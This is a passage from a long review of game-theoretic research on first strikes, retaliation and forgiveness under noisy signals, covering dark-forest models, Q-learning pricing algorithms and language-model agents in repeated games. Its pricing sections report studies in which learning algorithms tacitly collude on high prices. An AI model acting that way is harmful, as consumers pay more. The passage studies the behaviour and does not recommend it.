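Those remaining strikes also show why critics and defenders can disagree about the same attack. Both civilisations were universalist, so the strong one attacked a neighbour that posed no threat. But it attacked because it thought the neighbour was 50% likely to be selfish, and given that belief, striking could be its best choice. Information about the neighbour's values would have corrected the mistake, but more thought would not.

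Kuusela and Roy also conclude that selfish civilisations always create a warlike universe, but this depends on attacks carrying no penalty. In longer simulations, they varied the payoff for attacking from −0.2 to 0.1. When the payoff was positive, the stronger side attacked on every turn it had, so about half of all actions were attacks. When it was negative, there were very few attacks. At exactly zero, the stronger side attacked on about half of its turns. Kuusela and Roy found that its rival was usually too far behind for the stronger side to foresee any danger, so many of these attacks probably reflect indifference between two equally good options rather than fear.

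*What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (2024), an earlier simulation of alien civilisations, this one run with language models, is weaker evidence. Its militaristic civilisations attack weaker ones, but the designers had given the attackers a doctrine of pre-emptive force. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether an agent would arrive at that doctrine by reasoning.

### When a strike can fail

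Several of Kuusela and Roy's assumptions favour the attacker. Attacks and observations take no time, so a target can't grow stronger while a weapon is on its way. A stronger attacker always destroys its target completely. Nobody retaliates out of vengeance, and there are no other civilisations to respond. The two sides also know each other's location but can't communicate, even to say they are not a threat.

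Relaxing these assumptions makes a strike riskier. Dam quotes a 2013 argument by Janne Korhonen that an attacker escapes punishment only if it has identified its target correctly, hits it, destroys it completely and provokes no other civilisation. An attacker that is 95% sure of each of these four conditions still has a 19% chance of being punished.

Changkun Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* (2026) works out what happens when strikes can fail. The name comes from a novel by Liu Cixin in which civilisations stay silent and destroy any other they discover, because none can be sure of another's intentions. Ou formalised this argument and checked the proofs in Lean, a computer language for verifying mathematics. In the model, a strike succeeds with probability q. A failed strike reveals the attacker, and the target's return strike also succeeds with probability q. Let r be the chance that the other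 side will strike, M the loss from extinction and K the cost of launching. The expected losses are

waiting: rqM; striking: (1 − q)qM + K.

If K is small compared with M, striking is better when r > 1 − q. For example, if strikes succeed 60% of the time, an agent in Ou's model should hold back unless it thinks an attack is more than 40% likely. The size of the loss from extinction doesn't affect this threshold, because an attacker whose strike fails risks the same extinction as an agent that waits. In the previous section's example, the attacker didn't risk the victim's loss, so making that loss ten times worse cut the suspicion threshold from 14% to 2%.

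The novel also describes a "chain of suspicion", in which each side fears the other's fear until both are certain of attack. Ou shows that whether this happens depends on how many civilisations are hostile and how the others' thresholds for striking vary, as with the spread of attacks in the previous section. If 5% are hostile and all the others strike only when the risk is above 40%, the chain never starts.

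But striking can pass the even-odds test described earlier even when strikes aren't very reliable. That test determines the outcome here when each side has small private doubts about how well strikes work. If 5% of civilisations are hostile and there are even odds that a peaceful one strikes, the risk of attack is 52.5%, above the 40% threshold. Restraint becomes the safer choice only when strikes succeed less than 47.5% of the time.

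The case for hiding requires weaker assumptions than the case for striking. If extinction is bad enough, hiding is justified as long as some hostile civilisations exist and broadcasting makes detection more likely.

### Agents that nobody has seen

An agent that knows everything about its opponent may still not know who else is watching. Dam examined sixteen treatments of the decision to strike first, including Kuusela and Roy's, and found that ten assumed a complete list of the agents involved. In Dam's own model, which drops this assumption, an agent that wants to survive as long as possible has located another agent and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. Unseen agents may attack the first agent, help it or destroy the agent it has located, and they may base their choice on its decision.

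Dam tests this with an opponent known to attack at every opportunity, which looks like an ideal case for striking. The agent has a 90% chance of surviving any step in which nobody attacks it. The aggressor's attacks kill 99% of the time, and the agent's own strike succeeds 90% of the time. The aggressor can't attack in the first step, so the agent has a 90% chance of reaching the second whether or not it strikes. Its chance of reaching the third is 73% if it has struck and less than 1% if it has done nothing. On average, the agent is present at the start of 2.63 of the three steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it doesn't.

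Suppose instead that an unseen third party destroys the aggressor during the first step, then protects the agent if it held back and kills it if it struck. Doing nothing is now better by almost 0.9 steps. The agent can't rule out such a third party, however closely it has studied the aggressor.

Dam calculates how likely such interference can be before the case for striking is no longer secure. Let m be the number of extra steps the favoured choice gives if no unseen agent acts, a the chance of surviving a step without an attack, and n the number of steps after the first. The largest advantage that unseen agents could give to another choice is a(n − 1). The favoured choice remains better under every belief about what they might do as long as the chance that any of them acts is no more than

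m/(m + a(n − 1)).

In words, this is the favoured choice's lead, divided by the sum of that lead and the largest advantage that unseen agents could give to another choice. In the example, it is 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445. The table gives the limit for longer periods:

| Steps after the first | Lead from striking, if no unseen agent acts | Largest advantage unseen agents could give to holding back | Highest safe chance that one acts | The same, if unseen agents never help |
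|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 steps | 0.9 steps | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 3.0 steps | 4.5 steps | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 7.3 steps | 179 steps | 0.039 | 0.474 |

Over two hundred steps, a 4% chance that an unseen agent acts is enough to put the case for striking in doubt. The limit falls this low because other dangers will probably kill the agent within a few dozen steps even if it defeats the aggressor, whereas a powerful protector could keep it alive for all two hundred. If unseen agents never help, the limit stays near 47%, so the 4% figure matters only to an agent that takes the possibility of such a protector seriously.

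Distance also matters, because a faraway agent needs time to learn what happened and respond. Over six later steps, the limit rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if no unseen agent's response can arrive before the fifth step. But Dam argues that no agent can be certain it has seen every other agent nearby.

Dam states that "The results recommend no course", so they are not an argument for holding back. A similar limit applies to collaborating or doing neither. Above the limit, some belief about the unseen agents would favour a choice other than striking, but striking is not necessarily wrong. An agent with good evidence about how those agents would behave could still have reason to strike. The limit doesn't apply to an agent that knows every other choice would destroy it.

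Unseen agents can also make striking safer. In another of Dam's examples, the opponent is harmless, but a strong attacker and a weak one are hidden nearby. The strong one has already located the agent and can attack only once. If the agent strikes its harmless opponent, it reveals itself to the weak attacker, which attacks first. The strong attacker then expects a smaller chance of finding the agent alive, so it uses its attack elsewhere. On average, the agent is present at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing.

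Other recent models also include onlookers. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) analyses several games based on Liu's novels. Dam describes one as a volunteer's dilemma, in which many civilisations want a newly discovered planet gone but each would rather another carried out the attack. As the number of civilisations grows, the chance that at least one attacks approaches 1 − c/v, where c is what a civilisation loses by attacking and v is what it gains if the planet is removed. If c is a tenth of v, the chance approaches 90%, so the presence of many onlookers does little to protect the planet. In Kwan Hong Tan's 2026 agent-based simulation, civilisations that witness an attack become more hostile. According to Dam, Tan concludes that a Dark Forest emerges only under some conditions.

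### Seeing plots that are not there

Kuusela and Roy's level-1 civilisation attacked because it thought its rival was simpler than it really was. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and see a plan behind simple behaviour. Alon, Schulz and colleagues studied this with simulated agents in a bargaining game in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024). In each of twelve rounds, a sender offers a receiver part of a sum of money. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything.

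The simplest senders either make random offers or start low and then offer less after an acceptance and more after a refusal. A moderately sophisticated receiver can tell the two apart. It accepts what it can get from a random sender, since refusing won't change the next offer, but it refuses low offers from the second kind of sender until they improve. A more sophisticated sender exploits this by opening with an offer that looks random. The receiver stops bargaining, and the sender then offers as little as it can. A still more sophisticated receiver recognises the trick and gets a better deal.

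That receiver does worse with partners who aren't trying to deceive it. It takes about five rounds to recognize that a random sender is random, compared with two for the less sophisticated receiver. It makes a more harmful mistake with a rule-following sender, whose low opening offers don't match what it expects from a deceiver. It concludes that the sender is acting at random and accepts almost everything. Refusing would have brought better offers, but the receiver hardly ever refuses, so it never discovers its mistake.

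Alon and colleagues suggest that a similar process may contribute to paranoia. Their evidence about first strikes is indirect, because the misled receiver becomes passive rather than aggressive and the game gives it no way to attack. The simulations do show that deeper reasoning can lead an agent to form false beliefs about another agent, and that those beliefs can keep the first agent from testing them.

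When the researchers made the agents' choices much more erratic, the sophisticated receiver attributed odd offers to chance rather than to a plot. It became suspicious only when it had reason to think that a partner's apparent randomness was deliberate. An agent that knows accidents are common may therefore be less likely to mistake one for a betrayal.

However, an agent can become suspicious without deep reasoning. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) gave the less sophisticated receiver an alarm. It compares the sender's offers and the receiver's total earnings with what each type of sender the receiver knows would produce. If no type fits, the receiver refuses every later offer, as in grim trigger. The threat works because a sophisticated sender can foresee it. In one setting, the alarm cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%.

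The same alarm often went off with senders who really were random. The chance of a false alarm stayed below 50% under the loosest settings but rose to almost 100% under the strictest. Even with loose settings, the receiver's average earnings from a random sender fell from about 0.5 to 0.4 per round, because each false alarm ended the bargaining for good. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the alarm's yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence, so that an innocent mistake doesn't have to lead to permanent punishment. Another remedy is to match the depth of reasoning to the partner, but *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* describes this as a problem that is still unsolved.

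## What learning algorithms do when they cannot see each other's moves

Theorists specified tit-for-tat, contrition and trigger prices before testing them. A learning algorithm starts without such a rule and repeats whatever has earned the most. Firms increasingly use these algorithms for decisions such as pricing, so it matters whether they learn to retaliate through trial and error, and whether cooperation then survives noise.

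Most of the experiments use Q-learning. The algorithm keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, the situation may be the last round's pair of moves, which gives four situations, two actions and eight entries. After each round, the algorithm updates the entry for the action it has just taken:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (points earned + δ × best value in the new situation).

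The learning rate, α, determines how much one round changes the estimate. Suppose cooperating after mutual cooperation has a value of 20, the partner defects, leaving the algorithm with a payoff of 0, and the best value in the resulting situation is 12. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the estimate falls to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (0 + 10.8) = 19.08. The algorithm usually takes the action with the highest value, but it occasionally picks one at random to test the alternatives. If it does so in 10% of rounds, an otherwise cooperative algorithm defects in 5%, and its partner can't tell these random defections from mistakes or betrayals.

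### Pricing algorithms that see only the price

*Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) puts two Q-learners in a market based on Green and Porter's model. In each period, both firms choose an output between 70 and 105 units. The price equals a demand level, randomly set at 290 or 310, minus total output, and production costs nothing. Competing firms would make 100 units each and sell at an average price of 100, while a perfect cartel would make 75 each and sell at an average of 150. The algorithms see only the last period's price, so they often can't tell weak demand from a rival's extra output.

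The algorithms explore less as training goes on, and each run ends once neither algorithm's strategy has changed for 100,000 periods. By then, the firms earn 76% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make. If both firms produce the same steady amount, that profit implies an average price of about 126, which is only roughly halfway between the competitive price and the cartel's.

Calvano and colleagues also varied what the firms could see and how much demand fluctuated. The table gives the share of the cartel's extra profit that the algorithms earned. In the last column, demand ranged from 250 to 350 and firms had a wider choice of outputs.

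| | Steady demand | Small shocks | Large shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms see each other's output | 84% | 80% | 84% |
| Firms see only the price | 90% | 76% | 72% |

Hiding the rival's output makes the firms lose about 9 percentage points with small demand shocks and 18 with large ones, after allowing for the effect of uncertain demand itself.

High profits don't prove that the algorithms retaliate. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) shows that firms running independent price experiments can also arrive at prices that look collusive. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites research by Abada and Lambin that attributes such prices to imperfect exploration. An algorithm that has rarely tried undercutting may not have learned that it is profitable. To test for retaliation, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained algorithm to raise its output. Its rival raised output in response, and over several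 periods both returned to their earlier levels.

In Green and Porter's model, firms know when a price war should end, but an algorithm that remembers only the last price can't count periods. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms instead learned to produce more the lower the last price was. After the first round of punishment, the price recovers slightly, so the next round is milder and the price war gradually fades. Weak demand triggers the same response, as the theory predicts. With large shocks, the algorithms learned to ignore changes among high prices and to respond only mildly to lower ones. Demand shocks were present throughout training, but the researchers held demand steady in the forced-cheating test, so the evidence for price wars after weak demand comes from the rule the algorithms learned rather than a separate test.

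*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) finds that two competing Q-learners keep colluding if both observe the demand shocks that occur as they learn. If only one observes them, it cuts its price when demand is strong, the other responds as if its rival had cheated, and the resulting price wars lower prices at every level of demand.

### Shared and private luck

Some learning algorithms observe only their own payoffs. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, studied pairs of Q-learners that keep only two values, one for cooperating and one for defecting. On average, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2.5 and the cooperator gets 0. Actual payoffs vary randomly around these averages. In one version the random variation is the same for both players, and in the other each player has its own.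 The table shows how often both cooperated.

| Rounds with random exploration | Shared luck | Private luck |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 5% |
| 10% | 23% | 8% |
| 15% | 15% | 9% |
| 20% | 8% | 7% |
| 25% | 6% | 6% |

Cooperation lasts about equally long in both versions once it starts, but the versions differ in how players escape mutual defection. Both players need to start cooperating at about the same time, because a player that cooperates alone makes defection look better to its partner. A run of shared bad luck lowers both players' estimates of defection's value at the same time, while private luck often makes only one of them willing to cooperate.

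In Compte's remedy, which resembles generosity, each player adds a small, fixed bonus to its estimate of cooperation's value before comparing it with defection's. If each player chooses the bonus that earns it the most given its partner's choice, there are several equilibria with a positive bonus. Players in these equilibria average between 1.6 and 1.9 points whether luck is shared or private. When neither player has a bonus, they average 1.27 with shared luck and 1.12 with private luck. As with generous tit-for-tat, a player that is too lenient can be exploited. A player with a bonus of 0.12 averages about 0.5 points against a partner with none, while the partner averages 2.2. These learners never stop learning or exploring, so the noise is the same in training and in testing.

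### How random fluctuations help

*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) studies two learners that see each other's last moves correctly and use a close relative of Q-learning. The noise in their learning comes from exploration and from limited samples of experience. Only three strategies can be stable when both learners use them: always-defect; a form of grim trigger; and win-stay, lose-shift. Tit-for-tat is not among them. Of the two that can cooperate, only win-stay, lose-shift reliably returns to cooperation after one player experiments.

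To isolate the effect of fluctuations, Barfuss and Meylahn first calculated the outcome when every update used exact averages. Starting from random tables, at most 40–50% of pairs learned win-stay, lose-shift, and reaching that level required learning and exploration rates below about 0.1. When the learners used limited samples instead, the share rose above 80% and approached 100% for many settings. These simulations used δ = 0.99. Exploring in 30% of rounds led to little cooperation, while exploring very rarely slowed learning. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that fluctuations dislodge learners from the other two strategies more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift. On this account, noise keeps learners changing strategies until they reach one they are unlikely to leave, without making cooperation more profitable.

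The result depends on the temptation to defect, T. One of the study's two games has T = 4 and S = 0.6 when rescaled so that R = 3 and P = 1. By the study's formula, win-stay, lose-shift is stable in that game for δ above 0.5 when exploration is very rare, and above 0.6 when learners explore in 10% of rounds. With T = 5, as before, it is not stable for any δ below 1. The learners explored throughout learning, with no separate test phase, and never misread a move. The study is therefore evidence for cooperation under implementation errors, but it did not include perception errors.

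### Inferring intentions and anticipating learning

A learner that knows moves can misfire may do better by estimating what its partner intended. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, compared agents that do this with agents that take every move at face value, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents learn during the 5,000-round matches, so training and testing have the same noise. An agent judging a single defection treats it as an accident only if it had already put the chance that its partner meant to cooperate above 1 − ε, where ε is the error rate. With 5% errors, that threshold is 95%.

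When two of these agents met, inferring intent helped at an error rate of 5% but had no clear benefit at 10%. Between 10% and 15%, cooperation collapsed to a quarter of rounds. The agents then scored less than those that took moves at face value, whose cooperation declined gradually. Mahadew and Shock attribute the collapse to beliefs that reinforce each other. The agents look several rounds ahead, and one that gives its partner's goodwill a 90% chance of lasting another round gives it only a 48% chance of lasting seven. Agents that expect hostility retaliate, and their partners learn to expect hostility from this real retaliation.

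Tit-for-tat, whose rule never changes, doesn't set off this collapse. Agents that inferred intent did better against it than those that didn't, though this advantage nearly disappeared when the error rate reached 25%. Against win-stay, lose-shift, both kinds of agent learned to defect continually.

Other methods, known as opponent shaping, try to influence how the partner learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) explains that an early method, LOLA, accounts for how an agent's moves affect its partner's next update. LOLA requires knowing how the partner learns, and it ignores later effects. M-FOS instead learns from experience how to influence the partner over many updates. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) developed a method that allows for partners learning from noisy trials. *Towards Sustainable Investment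 Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes another method, Advantage Alignment, as able to handle partial observation. Neither is evidence that shaping prevents feuds after misread moves, because noise in a partner's training and seeing only part of a situation both differ from mistaking cooperation for defection.

### Long training and unfamiliar partners

Critics object that algorithms learn to collude only after very long training with a matched partner. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) note in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* that Q-learners in an earlier study by Calvano and colleagues, where prices were fully visible, took about 1.5 million rounds, or 43 years at one price change every 15 minutes. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices, and cites work in which enough exploration removes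 collusion.

Q-learning is too slow for a live market, so firms can train their algorithms in a simulation first, as *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) does. The resulting rule keeps the monopoly price after both firms have charged it, punishes a deviation with the competitive price, and returns to the monopoly price once both have charged the competitive one. This is win-stay, lose-shift applied to prices. However, the algorithm will probably face a different rival in a real market than it did in the simulation.

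When Luo and colleagues paired separately trained Q-learners and stopped them from learning further, the pairs could earn less than competing firms would. If they kept learning, some collusion returned within 10,000 rounds, or about three months at the same pace. When each firm chose its starting policy and learning rate to maximise its own profit, pairs earned about 70% of a cartel's extra profit at one equilibrium and about 50% at another. Pairs that had trained together could exceed 80%. When one firm had lower costs, collusion did not last, because that firm gained more by competing. All these agents saw past prices exactly, in training and in testing, so the experiment doesn't show whether separately trained agents could restore collusion from noisy signals.

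Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*. They tested a million pairs of learning settings over 40,000 rounds, also with visible prices. When rival designers each chose the settings that earned them the most, prices ended up only slightly above the competitive level. High prices required the designers to tune their algorithms jointly. These results may differ from Luo and colleagues' partly because Carissimo and colleagues' learners began untrained, so earnings lost in early experiments counted against them. Luo and colleagues' learners were already trained, and any earnings lost during training were not counted.

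Differences in learning speed can also help cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 learners that all play one another and adjust how often they cooperate after a partner cooperates and after a partner defects. In the simulations, 0.1% of moves misfire, and cooperation gives the partner twice what the cooperator gives up. Learners that all adjust at the same speed end up always defecting, but when their speeds vary widely, they reach generous tit-for-tat and forgive about half of defections.

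In both cases, the learners first stop forgiving. With these payoffs, cooperating more then raises a learner's payoff only if its partners are, on average, over 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Slow learners still reward cooperation at this stage, so the others benefit from cooperating too. But Wolfe and Plotkin's learners have exact information about which small change would raise their payoff, which makes their task easier than learning by trial and error.

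In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents in games half against other learners and half against randomly generated fixed strategies, without telling them which they faced. These agents learned to cooperate with one another. Agents that trained only with another learner ended up defecting, as did agents that knew whom they were facing. Weis and colleagues found that varied partners teach an agent to adapt during a game, which lets a partner pressure it into cooperating. When both agents adapt and apply pressure, they move towards mutual cooperation. No moves were misread in training or testing, so the experiment did not test how this process responds when cooperation is mistaken for defection.

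## How language models respond to an apparent betrayal

The learning algorithms in the previous section found their strategies over thousands or millions of rounds. A language model can play immediately, because it takes the rules and past moves as text and outputs its next move. Its response to a defection therefore depends on its earlier training and the wording of the prompt. Researchers study this by presenting the model with a defection and recording what it does next.

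Such tests can measure three things: how a model responds to a real defector, whom it is risky to forgive; how it responds to a defection when it has been told that moves sometimes go wrong; and whether it can infer from the moves alone that a defection was a mistake. Most experiments use real defectors, so they show how a model retaliates but not whether it allows for error.

### The first tests

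In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, first posted in 2023 and published in 2025, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 10 and the other got nothing. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in all the others. It rarely went back to cooperating, even when the researchers relabelled the options, changed their order, replaced points with dollars or coins, or added a cover story.

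This looks like grim trigger, but defection was also the profitable choice, so the experiment can't distinguish retaliation from exploitation. The program cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting, compared with the 72 it would have earned by going back to cooperating. GPT-4 also knew which round was the last, and the equilibrium in such a game is to defect in every round. When the researchers told it in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds.

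Akata and colleagues then told GPT-4 that other players sometimes make mistakes, and it started cooperating again after the defection. GPT-4 may have accounted for possible mistakes, or it may have treated the statement as a hint to be lenient.

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025), in *Nicer than Humans*, tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 over 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random. All three models were cautious but seldom defected first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving as long as the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds, while Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. An opponent that defects at random in 10% of rounds looks the same as a cooperator that defects by mistake 10% of the time. But these opponents didn't respond to the model's moves, so forgiving them gained nothing and always defecting would have scored best.

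### After one defection

In later experiments, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, told each model what had happened in the previous round and asked for its next move, 50 times for each possible outcome. They used the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and neutral labels for the moves. All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. The table shows how often they cooperated after the other outcomes. The last column shows the calculated time two copies of a model would take to return to cooperation after one mistaken defection, if they kept to these rates.

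| Model | Partner alone had defected | Model alone had defected | Both had defected | Rounds to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | Not until another mistake |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | 42% | About 9 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | Almost never |
| GPT-5 | About 0% | 54% | About 100% | About 3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 26% | 98% | 56% | About 4 |

Only Llama 3.3 ever left a partner's defection unpunished, as generous tit-for-tat does. GPT-4o played grim trigger. Claude Sonnet 4 played a strategy called Forgiver, which retaliates once and then cooperates. After a mistake, two Forgivers retaliate in turn, just as two tit-for-tat players do. But unlike tit-for-tat players, Forgivers cooperate after a round of mutual defection, so any further mistake ends the retaliation. If mistakes are rare, two Forgivers spend about half their time cooperating and half retaliating in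 turn, averaging about 2.75 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players.

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on newer models between August and October 2026. Each model played a copy of itself. The researchers set the outcome of the previous round, let both copies decide whether to apologise, showed each copy the other's decision and message, and asked for the next move. The table covers cases in which one copy had defected while the other cooperated.

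| Model | Defector cooperated next | Injured partner cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, defector apologised | 73% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no apology | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5, defector apologised | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, defector apologised | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3, defector apologised | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting, so there are too few cases without an apology to compare. When two copies of Claude played each other, both cooperated more often after an apology, but Claude chose when to apologise, so something else about those cases may explain the difference.

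Injured partners forgave much more often here than in Pal and colleagues' experiment. The newer models may be more forgiving, but the payoffs and prompts also differed, and Pal and colleagues' models could not apologise. GPT-5.5 and Gemini behaved similarly to contrite tit-for-tat, in which the player who defected cooperates while its partner may retaliate once. Each trial ended after that move, so it is unclear whether the retaliation would have led to further rounds of retaliation.

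Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, followed the response for longer. Two agents running on Gemini Pro repeatedly chose quantities in a market where each would choose 5 units if they competed and 3.75 if they cooperated. After they had settled on 3.75, the researchers made one of them choose 5.625, the most profitable way to cheat. The other responded with 5 units. Its most profitable reply was about 4.7, so it gave up a little profit to punish its partner. The researchers then made the agent that had cheated drop to 2.5 units, well below its fair share, and the other agent returned to 3.75.

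The agent therefore retaliated, and forgave its partner only after the partner had made a costly concession. A partner whose cooperation had been misread would have no reason to offer one. The prompt may also have encouraged this behaviour. In another game in the same paper, Yao and colleagues instructed agents to match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one. If the market agents had similar instructions, the test partly measures how well the model follows instructions.

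### Against a persistent exploiter

Retaliation is useful if it distinguishes partners worth keeping from those who will go on cheating. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five small open models, each playing 30-round games against fixed programs that never made mistakes. The programs all used zero-determinant strategies. Some were generous, and others were extortionate, meaning they cooperated just often enough to keep the larger share of the gains.

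Jung and colleagues measured the drop in cooperation after a betrayal. They took a model's cooperation rate after mutual cooperation and subtracted its rate after the partner alone had defected. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both score 1 on this measure, always-cooperate scores 0, and generous tit-for-tat with g = 1/3 scores 2/3. The measure shows whether a model retaliates but not whether it later stops retaliating.

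The three reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, averaged 0.49, while the two ordinary instruction-tuned models averaged −0.07. One of the latter, Llama 3.1, cooperated 28 percentage points more often after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation, which makes it easy to exploit.

The reasoning models had a different weakness. Some of their written reasoning considered only the current round, in which defecting always has the higher payoff. Qwen3 therefore defected without considering what its partner would do next. When Jung and colleagues added a sentence saying that the best move in one round may not give the highest total, the gap between Qwen3's cooperation with generous and with extortionate partners grew from 53 to 80 percentage points, while its drop in cooperation after betrayal stayed at about 0.9. The reminder made Qwen3 better at telling partners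 apart without making it more lenient toward defectors. It had no such effect on the instruction-tuned model.

### Inferring what a defection means

Few experiments test whether a model can recognise a mistake without being told about it. The closest ones test whether it can work out what sort of partner it has.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model in 30-round games against five simple strategies. The researchers didn't name the strategies to the model, which saw the last ten rounds. After each sentence of its reasoning, they measured the probability it assigned to each type of opponent.

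The model ended almost half of its rounds against tit-for-tat with the wrong answer. In 95% of those cases, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then dropped it. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly misidentified tit-for-tat as always-defect, so it kept defecting. Its answers also sounded more confident as the game went on, whether or not they were right.

After ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always-defect all look the same, so the record alone can't show which one the partner is playing. The model could find out more by cooperating once. It would lose 1 point at the payoffs used here, but if the partner plays tit-for-tat, the model can then earn 2 extra points in every later round. None of the five opponents made mistakes, so the experiment concerns an opponent's strategy rather than errors. It is still relevant to feuds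 that begin with an error, because the model mistook retaliation it had provoked for hostility.

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, examined how models respond to a teammate's unannounced failures. Three copies of a model played a series of escape games with one scripted teammate, whose failures they had to infer from conflicting answers or from a death. An agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle, and relying on a wrong answer could be fatal, so Chen used the amount of checking as a measure of distrust.

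Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 4.9 checks a game when it had no memory of earlier games, and 1.3 when it remembered that its teammate had always been reliable. If the teammate failed in the first game and never again, Opus averaged 2.1 checks a game over the next ten, so it regained some trust, but not all.

The timing of failures mattered more than their number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the scripted teammate after two failures in a row, but only 24% after two failures far apart. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. Tit-for-two-tats makes the same distinction, since it retaliates only after two defections in a row. Responding more strongly to consecutive failures makes sense if they suggest a lasting cause. But if errors occur independently at a constant rate, two in a row are no stronger evidence against the teammate than two far apart. Chen ran only ten series for each pattern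 of failures.

The models also differed in which teammates they checked after an early failure. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on the teammate that had failed, while Opus and Sonnet rechecked every teammate.

A model may also retaliate against a partner it judges to be sorry. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 with partners whose avatars showed emotions. In one explanation, a model described the partner's regretful expression as genuine remorse but added, "I must follow through with my punishment response". It reasoned that the partner might otherwise think it could keep defecting. Firms in Green and Porter's cartel model also fight price wars to deter future defection.

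Messaging may make forgiveness easier. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), where 10% of moves misfired, messaging raised the rate at which models resumed cooperating after mutual defection from 9% to 22%.

### When models remember more

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that a longer record often makes an agent less likely to recognise an isolated defection as an exception, although it should help. They had copies of seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the models could see, from 0 to 80. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and three others, which involved contributing to a common fund, entrusting points to a partner, and undercutting another player's claim. The researchers told the models that there was a 99% chance of another round and asked them to seek the highest long-term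 reward.

Cooperation declined as models saw more past rounds in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or more in the other ten. The prisoner's dilemma was the least affected. Five of the seven models cooperated almost every time in that game, whether they saw one past round or 80. Mistral-7B's cooperation rate fell from 97% with two visible rounds to 85% with 80, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 92% to 21%. Some models that kept cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated much less in other games as the history grew. For example, GPT-OSS-120B's contributions to the common fund fell from 75% to 4%.

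Liu and colleagues propose that an occasional stray defection provokes retaliation, and that with a long history both stay visible for many rounds, so the model continues the pattern of defection. With a short history, old defections drop out of view, which works as a kind of forgiveness. The researchers also counted words in the models' written reasoning. Words about betrayal and risk were about as common with long histories as with short ones, but words about trust and sustained cooperation were rarer. With long histories, the models seem to have given less weight to future gains rather than more weight to the risk of betrayal, although word counts are only a rough guide to why a model acts.

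Three further tests support parts of this account:

- **Replacing the history.** In the trust game, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. Since the prompt was equally long, the decline came from what the history contained and not from its length.
- **Removing written reasoning.** Models that gave only their decision were generally less affected. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 7% with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that lists past defections finds it easier to justify another.
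- **Training on forward-looking reasoning.** They trained Mistral-7B further on examples from the common-fund game that considered long-term consequences. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation in the trust game rose from 35% to 100%, and in the prisoner's dilemma from 85% to 100%.

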